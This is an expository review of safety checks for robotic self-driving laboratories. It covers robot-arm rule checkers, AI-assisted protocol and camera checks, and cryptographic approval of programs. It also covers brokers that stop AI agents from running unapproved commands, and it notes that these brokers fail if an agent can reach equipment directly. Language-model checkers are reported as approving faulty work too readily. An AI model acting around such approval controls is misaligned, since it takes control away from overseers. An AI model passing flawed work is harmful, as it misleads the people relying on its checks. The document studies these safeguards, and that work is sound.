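The Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia uses a robot arm to carry vials between a powder dispenser, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a shaker and a hotplate. The dispenser has a software-controlled glass door. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the arm has broken this door because a programmer forgot to include the command to open it.

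The devices' own limits could not prevent this. An arm may reject a command to move below the floor, but it has no information about the dispenser's door. Researchers had also written checks into their scripts, such as a 10 mg dose limit, but these were scattered through the code, and each programmer had to remember to add them.

RABIT puts the checks in one place. Wattoo and colleagues drew up its rules from three months of recorded commands, the Hein Lab's scripts and conversations with its researchers. Eleven of the rules should apply to most self-driving laboratories. For example, an arm cannot enter a device whose door is closed, and a door cannot close while an arm is inside. Four more apply only to the Hein Lab, including one that allows liquid into a container only if it already holds solid.

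The tool first reads every device's status and saves it as the current state. It then intercepts each command in turn. Systopia's *Robotic Arm Testbed*, a web page from the university group behind RABIT, lists the steps for adding powder to a vial. The table shows how RABIT's door rules apply to those steps.

| Command | What must be true first | What should be true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | The dispenser is not running | The door is open |
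| Move the vial into the dispenser | The door is open | The vial is inside |
| Close the door | The arm is not inside | The door is closed |
| Add powder | The door is closed | The dispenser is running |
| Stop adding powder | | The dispenser has stopped |
| Open the door | The dispenser is not running | The door is open |
| Move the vial to the shaker | The door is open | The vial is in the shaker |

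Suppose a programmer leaves out the first command. When the arm is about to enter the dispenser, RABIT looks up the precondition for that movement, which is a door status of 1 (open). The current status is 0, so RABIT raises an alert and halts the experiment before the arm moves.

Now suppose the command to open the door is present but the door jams. The precondition for opening the door holds, so RABIT predicts an open door and allows the command. It then checks the dispenser's status, which shows that the door is closed. This does not match the prediction, so RABIT reports a malfunction while the arm is still outside. The check works only if the dispenser measures the position of its door. If the status just repeated the last command received, it would match the prediction and the arm would hit the glass.

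A workflow on the same web page omits the second "open the door" step. The arm is supposed to take the vial out right after the dispenser stops, although the door closed two steps earlier. This may be a slip in the description, but a program that followed it literally should fail RABIT's door rule.

RABIT runs one more test on arm movements. If it has a simulator, it checks the whole path for collisions with the other devices, the walls and the floor. Without one, it checks only that the destination is empty, so the arm could still hit something on the way.

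The rule checks add about 0.03 seconds to each command, and the simulator raises this to about 2 seconds. In an experiment with 200 commands, the rule checks alone add about 6 seconds, while running them with the simulator adds nearly 7 minutes. Most of the simulator's delay comes from its graphical display, which Wattoo and colleagues planned to bypass in normal use.

RABIT stops the experiment whenever it finds a problem, because the Hein Lab recommended this. Wattoo and colleagues point out that stopping can be dangerous. For example, a halted arm might be holding a volatile substance where a person could bump into it. A laboratory may therefore need a safe way to finish certain steps before stopping, such as putting down a vial.

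### Sixteen unsafe changes

Testing a tool like RABIT requires running unsafe programs, so a mistake in the tool could wreck real equipment. Wattoo and colleagues therefore built a mock-up of the laboratory with two cheap educational robot arms and devices made of cardboard or toys. They first broke each rule on purpose, in the mock-up or the simulator, and RABIT caught every violation. This showed that the rules worked as written, but not that they covered the mistakes people make.

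For a harder test, the RABIT team asked a collaborator to act as a naive programmer and introduce bugs. The collaborator could delete commands, reorder them or change their settings, but could not move the equipment by hand, and made 16 potentially unsafe changes. RABIT caught 8 of them at first and 12 after the team revised it. Adding the collision simulator raised the total to 13, or 81%.

At the stage when RABIT caught 12, the results depended on what was at risk:

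| Possible damage | Unsafe changes | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Damage to the platform, walls or vial racks | 6 | 4 |
| Damage to expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |

RABIT raised no false alarms during testing. This matters because people start to ignore a tool that often interrupts them for no reason. Wattoo and colleagues visited another laboratory at the university that had stopped using its safety sensors, partly because of frequent false alarms.

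The team warns against treating the detection rate as RABIT's chance of catching unsafe behaviour in ordinary use. Establishing that chance would take experience in several laboratories and a much larger collection of bugs. The team revised RABIT after seeing which of the 16 changes it had missed, then tested it on the same 16, so the original 8 out of 16 is a better guide to how it would handle unfamiliar mistakes. With so few cases, even that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

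#### What RABIT could not detect

One change that RABIT missed sent the second arm, Ned2, to a spot near the vial rack while the first arm, ViperX, was still there, and the two collided. The arms came from different manufacturers and each used its own coordinates, so RABIT could not calculate the distance between them. The team tried converting both to a shared system, but the computed positions were off by 3 cm on average, so they kept the arms apart instead. Either only one arm moves at a time while the other stays folded in a known position, or an imaginary wall gives each arm its own space. This is a sensible fix, but it rules out experiments in which two arms have to work in the same space at once.

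Another change deleted the command to pick up a vial. The arm continued the experiment without the vial, and RABIT raised no alarm. The same thing could happen if a program closed the gripper before reaching the vial and opened it afterwards. RABIT's rules cover whether an arm is holding something, but the gripper had no pressure sensor or camera monitoring it, so RABIT had no measurement to check against them. The laboratory would need a sensor to detect these errors, because better rules would not help much without one.

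In a related case, the collaborator lowered the pickup position from 0.10 to 0.08 in the program's coordinates. RABIT stopped the arm from hitting the platform when the gripper was empty, but when the gripper held a vial, the vial hit the platform before RABIT raised an alarm. RABIT did not account for the extra length of the vial. After the team added the vial's dimensions, RABIT detected the error.

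The collaborator also commanded ViperX to move to a position far out of reach. The arm could not compute a path, so it skipped the command without reporting an error, and RABIT did not detect the problem. Skipping a command can cause a collision. For example, if ViperX has to go from A to C by way of B to avoid an obstacle, and someone mistypes B as an impossible position, the arm will go straight from A to C and hit the obstacle. RABIT caught the problem only when the team replayed the program in the simulator. Ned2 would have stopped with an error, so the danger of this mistake depends on the arm.

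RABIT also depends on an accurate description of the laboratory. A Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours entering device details and a rule, and the team then spent about four hours fixing the entries before an experiment could run. One location had a minus sign where it needed a plus. RABIT later caught all the unsafe commands this researcher tried, including an attempt to overfill a vial. But in a busy laboratory, people move and replace devices, and someone has to update the description each time.

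*LabApprentice* (2026) describes a riskier arrangement. An AI agent writes its own code for moving a robot arm, and every movement passes through software with fixed safety checks. These can keep the arm above the floor and outside a set of boxes that mark obstacles. But the agent supplies the boxes with its request, so if it overlooks a bottle, the checks won't account for it either. Checking movements against a separate map of the bench would be a much better test.

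### Rules about the experiment

RABIT's rules mostly protect equipment. A program can comply with them all and still ruin the data, for example by using the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then for a control that should contain no DNA. AEGIS, a system from Setty and colleagues, looks for such mistakes before the run. A language model checks the program against 22 written rules for common laboratory methods and lists any violations. The rules cover contamination, well order, missing steps and liquids that go to the wrong place.

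Setty and colleagues tested this check on 24 programs, 15 faulty and nine good. The faulty ones were 13 programs in which they had planted one error each, plus the two manufacturer's programs mentioned earlier that reuse tips. The nine good programs were also the manufacturer's.

They report the results as an F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *F* + *M*)

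*C* is the number of faults caught, *F* is the number of false alarms and *M* is the number of faults missed. A perfect checker scores 1. The best three of five language models each caught all 15 faulty programs and wrongly flagged one good program, for a score of 30/31, or 0.97. One of the three was a free model that anyone can download.

Simple pattern-matching without a language model missed five faulty programs and scored 0.74. It had trouble when an error depended on how several parts of the program worked together, such as a loop that reused a tip by default. Language models without the written rules flagged too many sound programs. GPT-4o, for example, flagged 10 of the manufacturer's 11 programs, including eight that were fine. The rules therefore mainly reduced false alarms.

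The 0.97 probably overstates how well AEGIS would catch new kinds of mistakes. Each planted error broke a rule already on the list, so the test measured whether AEGIS could apply known rules, as Setty and colleagues acknowledge. A laboratory with an unusual method would first have to write rules for it, as with PRISM's missing peeling step.

### Watching the liquid

AEGIS also has a camera that photographs the pipette tip during the run as it draws liquid, as it travels, as it dispenses and afterwards. Software compares these pictures with examples of normal pipetting. If a well looks unusual, the software sends the pictures of that well to a vision-language model, which decides whether to pause the robot.

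Setty and colleagues first tested the comparison software alone, using a large pipette that holds up to 1,000 µL. The software caught 23 of 36 planted failures and raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal wells, for an F1 of 0.71. That score overstates how well it worked, because a detector that raised an alarm on every well would have caught all 36 failures with 10 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.88. At the chosen setting, the software flagged normal wells almost as often as failed ones (60% versus 64%).

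Ten normal wells is a very small sample, and the software's scores were more useful than this threshold suggests. Given one failed well and one normal well, it would score the failed one as more abnormal about 80% of the time. Setting a threshold was harder because lighting and camera position changed from plate to plate. Still, the result explains why AEGIS does not let this software pause the robot without a second check.

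With the 20 µL pipette, the F1 score fell to 0.47 and the software caught only about 31% of failures. The tip takes up so few pixels that the liquid is barely visible in the images. Adding more training images did not help, so the laboratory would need a better camera or one closer to the tip.

The team then tested the whole system on a real robot with the large pipette. They planted one failure in each run and repeated each test five times. In the default mode, the vision-language model reviewed only wells that looked unusual. In the other mode, it reviewed every well except the first six, which the system uses for calibration.

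| Planted failure | Liquid | Caught in default mode | Caught when the model reviewed every well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the liquid dispensed | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Only part of the liquid dispensed | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Only part of the liquid dispensed | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip on the pipette | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |

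Reviewing every well made a large difference when coloured liquid stayed in the tip, because the liquid was visible to the model. It did not help when the tip had never filled, because a tip is also empty after dispensing normally, and the model tended to treat the transfer as normal.

The system's main weakness was water, because clear liquid in a clear tip is nearly invisible from the front, especially at the webcam's low resolution. But in the earlier test, the comparison software caught 8 of 12 failures with water, the same as with red dye, apparently by detecting faint changes in the tip's appearance. The live system lost that signal at a later stage, so better software might recover some of it. Setty and colleagues think a camera pointed down into the plate would be more reliable, because it could measure how much liquid had arrived.

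The PCR plate experiment would be difficult for AEGIS because the transfers, between 5 and 20 µL, call for a small pipette and the liquids are normally clear. If the pipette drew air instead of template, the camera would probably miss it. The expensive machines with pressure sensors avoid this problem because they don't rely on a camera. Hamilton's machines compare the pressure in each channel with the expected curve for that type of liquid.

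AEGIS also reacts slowly. It takes about 9.5 seconds to detect a failure and send a pause request. The robot then stops at the next convenient point in the program, on average about 13 seconds after the failure. This may be soon enough to protect the next well if the program uses a fresh tip for each one, but if several wells share a tip, the robot may already have contaminated the next well.

#### Checking the deck with a camera

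Cameras do better with large objects. The checker from Qiu and colleagues compares a webcam picture of the deck with the protocol's required layout. When the deck was loaded correctly, it identified the labware in 95.1% of 348 observations, taking a few seconds per picture. Most of its mistakes involved one metal block that closely resembled another. It picked the wrong block in 15 of 29 pictures, so an operator would have seen a false warning for about half of those pictures.

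The deck in this test was set up correctly, so the test measured false warnings more than missed mistakes. Qiu and colleagues say they still need to collect real setup errors to find out how many the checker catches. The checker cannot measure volumes or detect a single missing tip, and it does not stop the robot if the operator ignores a warning.

It would probably also miss a plate that an operator had rotated by 180 degrees, since it checks the labware's type and slot. Tecan's commercial system, DeckCheck, compares a photograph of the deck with a stored one, but according to its manual it cannot flag rotated plates. A barcode or coloured mark on one side of the plate might solve this better than a more powerful camera model.

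### Turning written safety rules into checks

Laboratories already have many safety rules, but most are in manuals written for people. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn such rules into checks on a robot's actions. For example, a safety manual may forbid mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach. LabGuard turns this rule into a check that applies whenever the robot is about to pour, transfer or mix. The check blocks the robot from pouring one chemical into a container that holds the other. Other checks can modify an action, for example by slowing the arm.

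The translation is still unreliable. When Yang and colleagues tested LabGuard on rules from types of sources it had not been trained on, it reproduced the exact condition only 23% of the time. It was better at identifying which actions a rule applied to, and that is often sufficient to trigger the right check.

Yang and colleagues report that unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of simulated episodes with LabGuard, compared with 39.5% when an untrained version of the same language model wrote the checks. This comparison shows the value of training the model to write checks, but not how much safer a robot becomes when a laboratory adds LabGuard.

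In a second test, which is easier to interpret, the team replayed 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. LabGuard caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios and raised false alarms on 7 of the safe ones. When people supplied perfect translations, the same checks caught 54. So 13 misses came from translation errors, and the other 16 came from dangers that LabGuard could not check for, including reactions that give off heat, like the one that destroyed T2's plant.

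All of these tests took place in simulation, where the software can read the contents, volume and temperature of every container. A real laboratory would have to measure these or track them in a ledger, and a mislabeled bottle could cause the bleach rule to fail. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish safety in a real laboratory.

#### LabEvolver's three levels

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LabEvolver*, tested their checks on a real robot arm with a balance and a pH meter. A language model chooses each action, such as pouring acid into a beaker, and the action has to pass three levels of checks before the arm moves:

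- The interface check tests whether the command has the right form.
- The procedure check tests whether the action makes sense at this point. For example, the arm cannot pick up the pH meter while it is holding a test tube.
- The physical check tests whether the action and any measurement are possible in the current state.

If an action fails the check, the software returns the reason and the language model plans again. If it passes, the arm carries it out, and readings from the balance and pH meter update the record of the beaker's contents. This checks the physical effect well because the instruments measure the quantities that matter. In a separate pouring test with water, sugar solution and olive oil, 41 of 43 pours were within 0.2 g of the target. The balance worked equally well for clear liquids.

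LabEvolver also saves lessons from earlier runs, such as how much acid to add first. Wang and colleagues report that this reduced blocked actions by 60% and completion time by 48% when the robot had to bring a solution to about pH 5. They compared it with a standard method in which the model reasons after each step but keeps no memory between runs. The 60% figure is based on very few blocked actions, which fell from five to two across three language models.

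A drop in blocked actions suggests that the planner proposed fewer bad steps, but it is weak evidence about the checks, because the count would also fall if they became worse at recognising bad steps. Wang and colleagues do not report how many unsafe actions got past the checks. They acknowledge that the safety rules, which people wrote, may not cover new kinds of failure.

### After a mismatch

When a check stops a run, a person or an AI system has to work out what went wrong. Anthropic gives an example from Genentech, where Claude was helping to run a protein test. Foam in the samples caused errors. Claude treated these as software bugs until the researchers corrected it, and rewriting the program alone would not have removed the foam.

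Some laboratories want the software to handle the repair too. In a demonstration by Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation, a robot arm went to collect a rack of tubes, but the rack was missing. Automata's software queried Claude, and cameras showed that the rack was in the centrifuge. Claude prescribed taking the rack out, putting it on the scanner and scanning it again. The software changed the plan and carried on without an operator.

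This could save an overnight experiment, and Automata says misplaced labware accounts for about 80% of its robot-arm errors. But the repaired run includes steps that were not in the original plan. A rack found in a centrifuge may have been spun, which could separate the samples. Automata does not mention checking for this, and without a check the arm could complete every recovery step correctly and still pass unsuitable samples to the next machine.

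*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes a more cautious approach, in which the laboratory decides in advance how to slow down or stop safely after a fault. Reviewers could approve this procedure along with the main plan, so the software would not have to create one when a fault occurs. The developers of this approach have not yet completed tests on real hardware.

### Safe commands that nobody approved

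All of these tools check whether a command is safe, whether it follows the rules of a method, or whether the equipment carried it out. Suppose reviewers approve 5 mg of powder and someone later changes the program to 8 mg. The dose is still below the Hein Lab's 10 mg limit, the door opens and closes at the right times, and the dispenser works. The final state also matches RABIT's prediction, because RABIT based that prediction on the edited command.

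The other tools would also miss the change in template volume from 5 µL to 10 µL in the earlier example. AEGIS has rules about fresh tips and missing ingredients, but it has no record that these reviewers chose 5 µL. Its camera would show a normal transfer, and the deck would look right in a webcam image.

Conversely, RABIT can stop an experiment that reviewers have approved. At the Hein Lab, where the rule is to add the solid first, it would block an approved run that adds liquid before powder. The rule may still be a good one.

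A laboratory could also use these tools to check commands against the numbers in the plan. RABIT lets users write extra rules, so someone could require the dose to be exactly 5 mg. That number would have to come from the approved plan, not the program, because otherwise an edit to the dose in the program would also change the limit. This check is separate from checking that the arm won't hit a glass door.

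## Comparing the robot program with the approved plan

Software can catch a safe but unapproved edit, such as the doubled template volume, only by comparing the program with what the reviewers accepted. This is easiest when the plan fixes every step before the run, as in the PCR plate experiment. A laboratory can check that the file is the approved one, compare the plan and the program step by step, or compare the plan with a log of the commands the machines received.

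### Digests and signatures

SHA-256, a widely used method for computing digests, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. Nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. The quantum-dot experiment used a digest to make the robot run only the file that the agent had tested. Software can instead tie the run to an approval by storing the digest when the reviewers approve the program.

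Someone who can edit both the program and the stored digest can change the program and then update the digest to match. A digital signature prevents this. The reviewer's software creates the signature from the digest and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the reviewer signed this exact file. Nobody can produce a valid signature for an edited version without the secret key.

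The digest also has to cover the right files. If the laboratory computes the digest only from PRISM's list of 18 commands, someone can double the template volume in the separate pipetting program and the digest will still match.

Some settings are in neither file. A pipetting program may set the tip to stop 1 mm above the bottom of a well, but the equipment definition specifies where the bottom is, and the calibration determines where the plate is. In VERID's dye test, the tips had to be 1.5 mm higher for the dye to mix properly, so a calibration error of that size could spoil an experiment without changing the program. A software update could also spoil one. Setty and colleagues point out that a loop in an OT-2 program can take its tip-changing behaviour from a default setting, so if an update changed that default, the same program might start reusing tips.

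A laboratory can cover most of this by listing the digest of every file and the version of all software, and having the reviewer sign the list. Calibration values don't suit such a list because technicians are supposed to change them, so it is better to check that the new values are within an agreed distance of the old ones.

A matching digest doesn't show that the approved file was correct. Claude Opus 4.1's first program in the PRISM tests lacked two "open" commands. If a reviewer had approved it, its digest would still have matched before every run.

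Digests also change after edits that don't affect what the robot does, such as adding a comment to the program. Software can avoid this by rewriting each file in a standard form before computing the digest. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) explains that without this step, two equivalent requests can produce different digests, and it may be unclear what someone authorised.

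*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives the example of three requests to send the same email. One lists its fields in a different order, and another has an extra empty field and a stray space after the message. All three reduce to the same standard form, so they have the same digest.

Someone in the laboratory has to decide which differences between the program and the plan can safely be ignored. Hsu and colleagues note that the order of adding reagents doesn't matter in their PCR experiment, whereas Cell Painting requires staining and washing in sequence. Converting the program and the plan to a standard form that sorts the liquid transfers would be harmless for PCR but could hide a serious mistake in Cell Painting.

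### Putting the plan and the program into a common form

A step-by-step comparison shows where two files differ. It also works for documents that could never be identical, such as an English plan and a robot program, once software has converted them into a common form.

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such form. The system turns an English protocol into a network of operations and then into a list built from 26 standard actions, such as transferring liquid or incubating a plate. For example, an instruction to add 100 µL of blue dye to every occupied well is one operation in the network and 17 transfers in the list, one for each well. The conversion from network to list follows fixed rules and standardises the units, so 0.1 mL and 100 µL are written the same way.

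With both documents in this form, software can pair up the steps and report any that are missing, added, reordered or altered. In the edited plate experiment, it would report two altered steps, one for each test well, with 5 µL in the plan and 10 µL in the program.

The two documents also need the same level of detail. The F1 score from the AEGIS tests, 2*C* / (2*C* + *F* + *M*), can be used here if *C* is the number of matching steps, *F* the number added and *M* the number missing. The correct 18-command program for the plate experiment would score only 10/23, or 0.43, if compared directly with a biologist's five-step plan, because it has 5 matching steps, 13 added and none missing.

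Someone therefore has to expand the plan first. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this with fixed rules for ELISA, a test that uses antibodies to measure proteins. "Wash four times" becomes 34 device commands, and reading the plate becomes 12. A laboratory could expand its approved plan with similar rules and compare the result with the robot program. But if it had used the same rules to write the program, a mistake in them would appear in both, and the comparison would not reveal it. A person can catch such a mistake by checking the expanded list before approving it.

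LabCompiler complicates this comparison because it repairs mistakes it finds in the English protocol before translating it. It compares each repaired version with the original to make sure the valid parts have not changed, and stops after 12 rounds if the result still fails. If reviewers approved the original, even a good repair changes what they approved. But LabCompiler records the reason for each repair, so reviewers could approve the changes without rereading the whole protocol.

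### How a score of 0.94 hides two collisions

Hsu and colleagues compared each language model's first program with the correct list of 18 commands. Claude Opus 4.1's program matched 16 of them, added none and left out two:

F1 = 2 × 16 / (2 × 16 + 0 + 2) = 0.94

The missing commands would have opened the thermocycler and the plate reader, so the plate would hit the first closed device and, if the run continued, the second. The table shows how other differences would affect the score.

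| Difference from the correct 18 commands | F1 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Both "open" commands missing | 0.94 | Two collisions |
| Both "open" commands present but too late | 0.89 | The same two collisions |
| "Peel" missing | 0.97 | The reader measures through the seal and the data are worthless |
| Final "open" missing | 0.97 | The plate stays in the reader until someone opens it |
| One unnecessary plate movement added | 0.97 | Probably none |
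| Template volume doubled in the pipetting file | 1.00 | The enzyme mix is too dilute |

A late command lowers the score twice, because it counts as both a missing command and an extra one. The program that never opened the devices therefore scores higher than one that opened them too late, although both would cause the same damage.

GPT-5's program had one unnecessary plate movement, which Hsu and colleagues considered harmless and left out of its score of 1.00. Three such movements, if counted, would have lowered the score to 0.92, below that of the program with two collisions.

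A laboratory should therefore judge each difference by its consequences and use the score only as a rough summary. It could stop the run for any missing command or changed quantity, but only record an extra movement between two empty positions. It should set these rules before it sees any differences, because most differences look harmless to staff who have already loaded the deck and want to go home.

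Harmless differences can also cause most of the warnings. If 2 runs in 100 contain a dangerous difference, and the comparison flags both of them along with 10 safe runs, only one warning in six is worth acting on.

Clearer plans prevent some of these warnings. For example, the models in the Cell Painting test interpreted "room temperature" differently. Reviewers could replace the phrase with an acceptable range, and any value within that range would pass the comparison.

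### Using a language model to compare them

A language model can compare an English protocol directly with device commands. Choi and colleagues tested this on 30 ELISA protocols from commercial kits. One model converted each protocol into structured steps, and fixed rules turned those into commands. A second model compared the protocol, the structured steps and the commands, checking for missing steps, wrong values and steps out of order. If it found a problem, the first model tried again, up to three attempts in total.

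The result depended heavily on which model did the checking. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick approved faulty work too readily, so repeated attempts hardly improved it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was stricter, and with its feedback the accuracy of two mid-range models rose from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8, measured against answers experts had agreed on.

Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed many protocols that did not fully match the experts' answers. It eventually passed about 40% of the protocols from GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model, whose average accuracy was only about 0.13. If all the protocols that passed had been fully correct, that average would have been at least 0.4. Assuming each protocol counts equally in the average, at most about a third of those that passed can have matched completely. Some of the mismatches may have been harmless, since the measure gives credit only for exact matches.

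A newer model would probably catch more errors, but a laboratory can't tell from the pass rate alone, because a checker that misses errors also passes most programs. The laboratory would have to plant errors in some programs and count how many the model catches. It is safer to use the language model only to turn the plan's English into structured steps, have a person approve those steps, and use ordinary software to compare them with the robot program.

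### Comparing the log with the plan

A log comparison uses the commands that the control software sent, so it can reveal problems that are not in the program file, such as a command that the software sent twice after losing its connection or a step that an operator skipped by hand. Reviewers have to compare the log with the approved plan, because if someone edited the template volume in the program, the log would still match the program.

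The log also needs enough detail. In PRISM, the volumes would have to come from the liquid handler's own log. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes linking each run's original inputs, device commands, replies and safety decisions, so that someone can replay the run and look for differences. With such a record, a reviewer could tell a bad instruction from an instruction that the safety software blocked or that a device failed to carry out.

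Logs from several devices are hard to combine because the devices' clocks may differ. Setty and colleagues found that the clocks on their OT-2 and their workstation typically differed by about 25 seconds, and they corrected for this at the start of each run. If the clocks on the thermocycler and the robot arm differed by that much, a combined log could show a plate arriving before the lid opened even though the run had gone correctly, or it could hide a real mistake. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* therefore proposes recording which event caused which, as well as the times.

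Even a complete log may not show what physically happened. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in engineering software. An AI agent is supposed to change the cooling channels in a battery plate from 1.5 mm to 1.6 mm wide. The software saves the design and reports success, but the channels are still 1.5 mm wide. If a robot arm silently skips a movement, as one did in the RABIT tests, a log of the commands sent to it can still match the plan.

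A log comparison after the run comes too late to save the samples, but it can still keep a bad result out of the model that chooses the next experiment. The table shows how all three comparisons would handle examples of the four kinds of drift.

| Drift | Digest | Step comparison | Log comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation error: an "open" command is missing | Misses it if the approved file already had the error | Catches it if the expanded plan includes the command | Catches it on the same condition |
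| Edit after approval: template volume doubled | Catches it if the digest covers the pipetting file | Catches it if the comparison includes the pipetting file | Catches it if the log records volumes |
| Changed surroundings: a plate is rotated | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless a sensor records the plate's orientation |
| Execution fault: the pipette draws air | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it on an OT-2, but a pressure log could reveal it |

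### Changes between the check and the run

A comparison that was correct when the software made it can be out of date by the time the robot moves. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) judged that 56 of 66 everyday tasks for AI agents relied on information that could change before the agent acted on it.

If the controller checks a file and then opens it again to run it, someone could replace the file in between. The controller can prevent this by loading the file once, computing the digest of the loaded copy and running that same copy.

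The deck is harder to protect, because a colleague might borrow a rack of tips after the check and no digest would reveal it. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a laboratory robot that will not start a series of experiments until a technician has completed the setup at the robot's own computer. This puts a person next to the equipment just before the experiments start, though someone could still move a plate afterwards.

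A camera can monitor the deck until the run starts. In one demonstration by Qiu and colleagues, a rack of tips was in slot C3 instead of B3, and their checker marked it as missing from B3 and misplaced at C3. The checker takes the expected layout from a separate library, so someone has to keep that library consistent with the robot program. Qiu and colleagues suggest generating the layout directly from the program in future. That would remove one source of mismatches, but if someone edited a slot number in the program, the expected layout would change with it.

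The approved plan can also change. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent analysed 28 reaction wells with a real instrument. A researcher approved a limit of 20 injections for the campaign, then decided about 20 minutes later to measure every well and raised the limit to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval process.

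This did no harm, because the researcher who raised the limit had also approved the original one, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But anyone who later checked against the record would have taken 30 as the approved limit. The software should have let the researcher approve an amendment and kept both versions, because people will work around a system that blocks legitimate changes.

Faramesh, the system Fatmi describes, makes this kind of edit easier to detect by storing each record's digest in the next record. If someone alters an old record, its digest no longer matches the stored one. They could still hide the change by rewriting all the later records, so it helps to keep a copy of the latest digest somewhere else.

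### Letting only approved commands run

Faramesh also controls whether an AI agent's action can run. It puts the proposed action into a standard form, computes a digest, and then allows the action, refuses it or waits for a person to decide. The permission applies only to that digest, and the software that carries out actions is supposed to reject anything without a valid permission. Faramesh blocks the action if the rules are unavailable or the decision takes too long. A typical decision took about 2 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, so speed should not be a problem for a laboratory. Fatmi deliberately does not address whether the approved action was the right one.

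He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe a similar system for AI agents that manage cloud computing. The agent has no password that would let it make changes itself. Instead, it receives a signed certificate that specifies the approved operation, its target and its settings. It takes this to the broker, a separate program that checks several things:

- The request matches the certificate.
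- The certificate is still valid and nobody has revoked or used it.
- The system has not changed too much since the approval.

If everything is in order, the broker creates a temporary credential for that one operation and carries it out. Suppose an agent has approval to open a network port for a group of computers, but someone shuts down that part of the network first. The broker would refuse the request because the approval no longer fits the situation.

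In the plate experiment, a broker like this would reject a request to transfer 10 µL of template if the certificate listed 5 µL. It might not detect a missing command, because a missing command produces no request. If the program omitted the command to open the thermocycler, the command to move the plate would still match its certificate. The broker could catch the error if that certificate required an open lid. Alternatively, the laboratory could number the commands and allow command 6 only after command 5 has finished.

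Numbering the steps would also help with repeated commands. When Faramesh receives identical requests, it carries out only one of them, which is useful if an agent accidentally asks for the same refund twice. But the plate program has to open the thermocycler once to insert the plate and again to remove it. Without step numbers, the two commands could have the same digest, and the second might never run.

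He and Yu also guard against repeated commands. If the broker crashes when a command may already have gone out, it treats the certificate as used unless it can prove that nothing happened. The rule makes sense for pipetting, where repeating a completed transfer would double the volume, but it could leave an overnight experiment waiting until morning for someone to approve the next step.

Both designs fail if the agent can reach the equipment without going through the broker. Cloud services can reject changes from anyone except the broker, but some laboratory instruments accept commands from any computer on the same network. The laboratory would have to isolate these instruments so that only the broker could reach them, and decide how to handle commands that people enter on the touchscreen. Fatmi tested a system on software tasks, as did He and Yu, so how well either design would work with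 laboratory robots is still unknown.

### Master copies in factories and regulated records

Factories already compare running programs with approved copies. Many use programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that operate pumps, valves and conveyors. An engineer can often change a controller's program from a laptop while the plant is running. To find such changes, a plant can keep a master copy, regularly read the program back from the controller and list the differences. A robotic laboratory could do the same with its liquid handler. This would be a better test than checking a copy on a server, because the robot may not be using that copy.

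Some differences between the program and the approved plan are harmless. Factory operators may adjust a timer or a target temperature every day, so it makes sense to check that the program's logic matches the plan exactly and that the adjustable values are within their permitted ranges.

The comparison also depends on reading the program back correctly. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, changed the controllers' code and altered the engineers' software to hide the changes. An engineer who used an infected computer to compare the program with the master copy would have seen no difference.

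Drug companies must follow rules that protect the approved record itself. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires many of their systems to keep a time-stamped history of changes that leaves earlier entries visible. Electronic signatures must be linked to their records so that nobody can move them to another record by ordinary means. Where appropriate, the system must also enforce the permitted order of steps. A change history like this would have kept the original limit of 20 injections visible after the change to 30, but someone would still have had to check it.

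### How much drift a comparison would catch

A limited search found no laboratory study that planted differences between an approved plan and a robot program or its log, then measured how many a comparison caught. The AEGIS test with planted errors came closest but checked programs against general laboratory rules instead of an approved plan.

Li and colleagues created a much larger test with 2,000 faulty protocols, 500 for each of four types of error. One example changes an incubation temperature from 37°C to 4°C, and another deletes a step that stops a reaction before the cells are washed. The system being tested has to find and repair these errors without seeing the correct protocol. That is harder than comparing two versions, so the results can't show how well a comparison would work.

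Digests hardly need such a study, because any edit to a covered file will change the digest. However, the laboratory may not have covered the right files. Step and log comparisons need more testing, because the conversion into a common form can lose information or change its meaning.

A good test of the comparison would start with approved plans and correct programs, then introduce one change at a time, including changes to the pipetting file and the equipment definitions. It would include harmless changes to measure false alarms, and report results separately for changes that cause collisions, ruin data or have no effect. It would need many examples of each, because a comparison that caught all 30 planted volume changes could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence. If it caught all of 300 planted changes, that limit would fall to about 1%. Software could plant 300 changes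 in program files quickly, but someone would have to make physical changes, such as rotating a plate, by hand.

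## Checking AI agents that choose steps during a run

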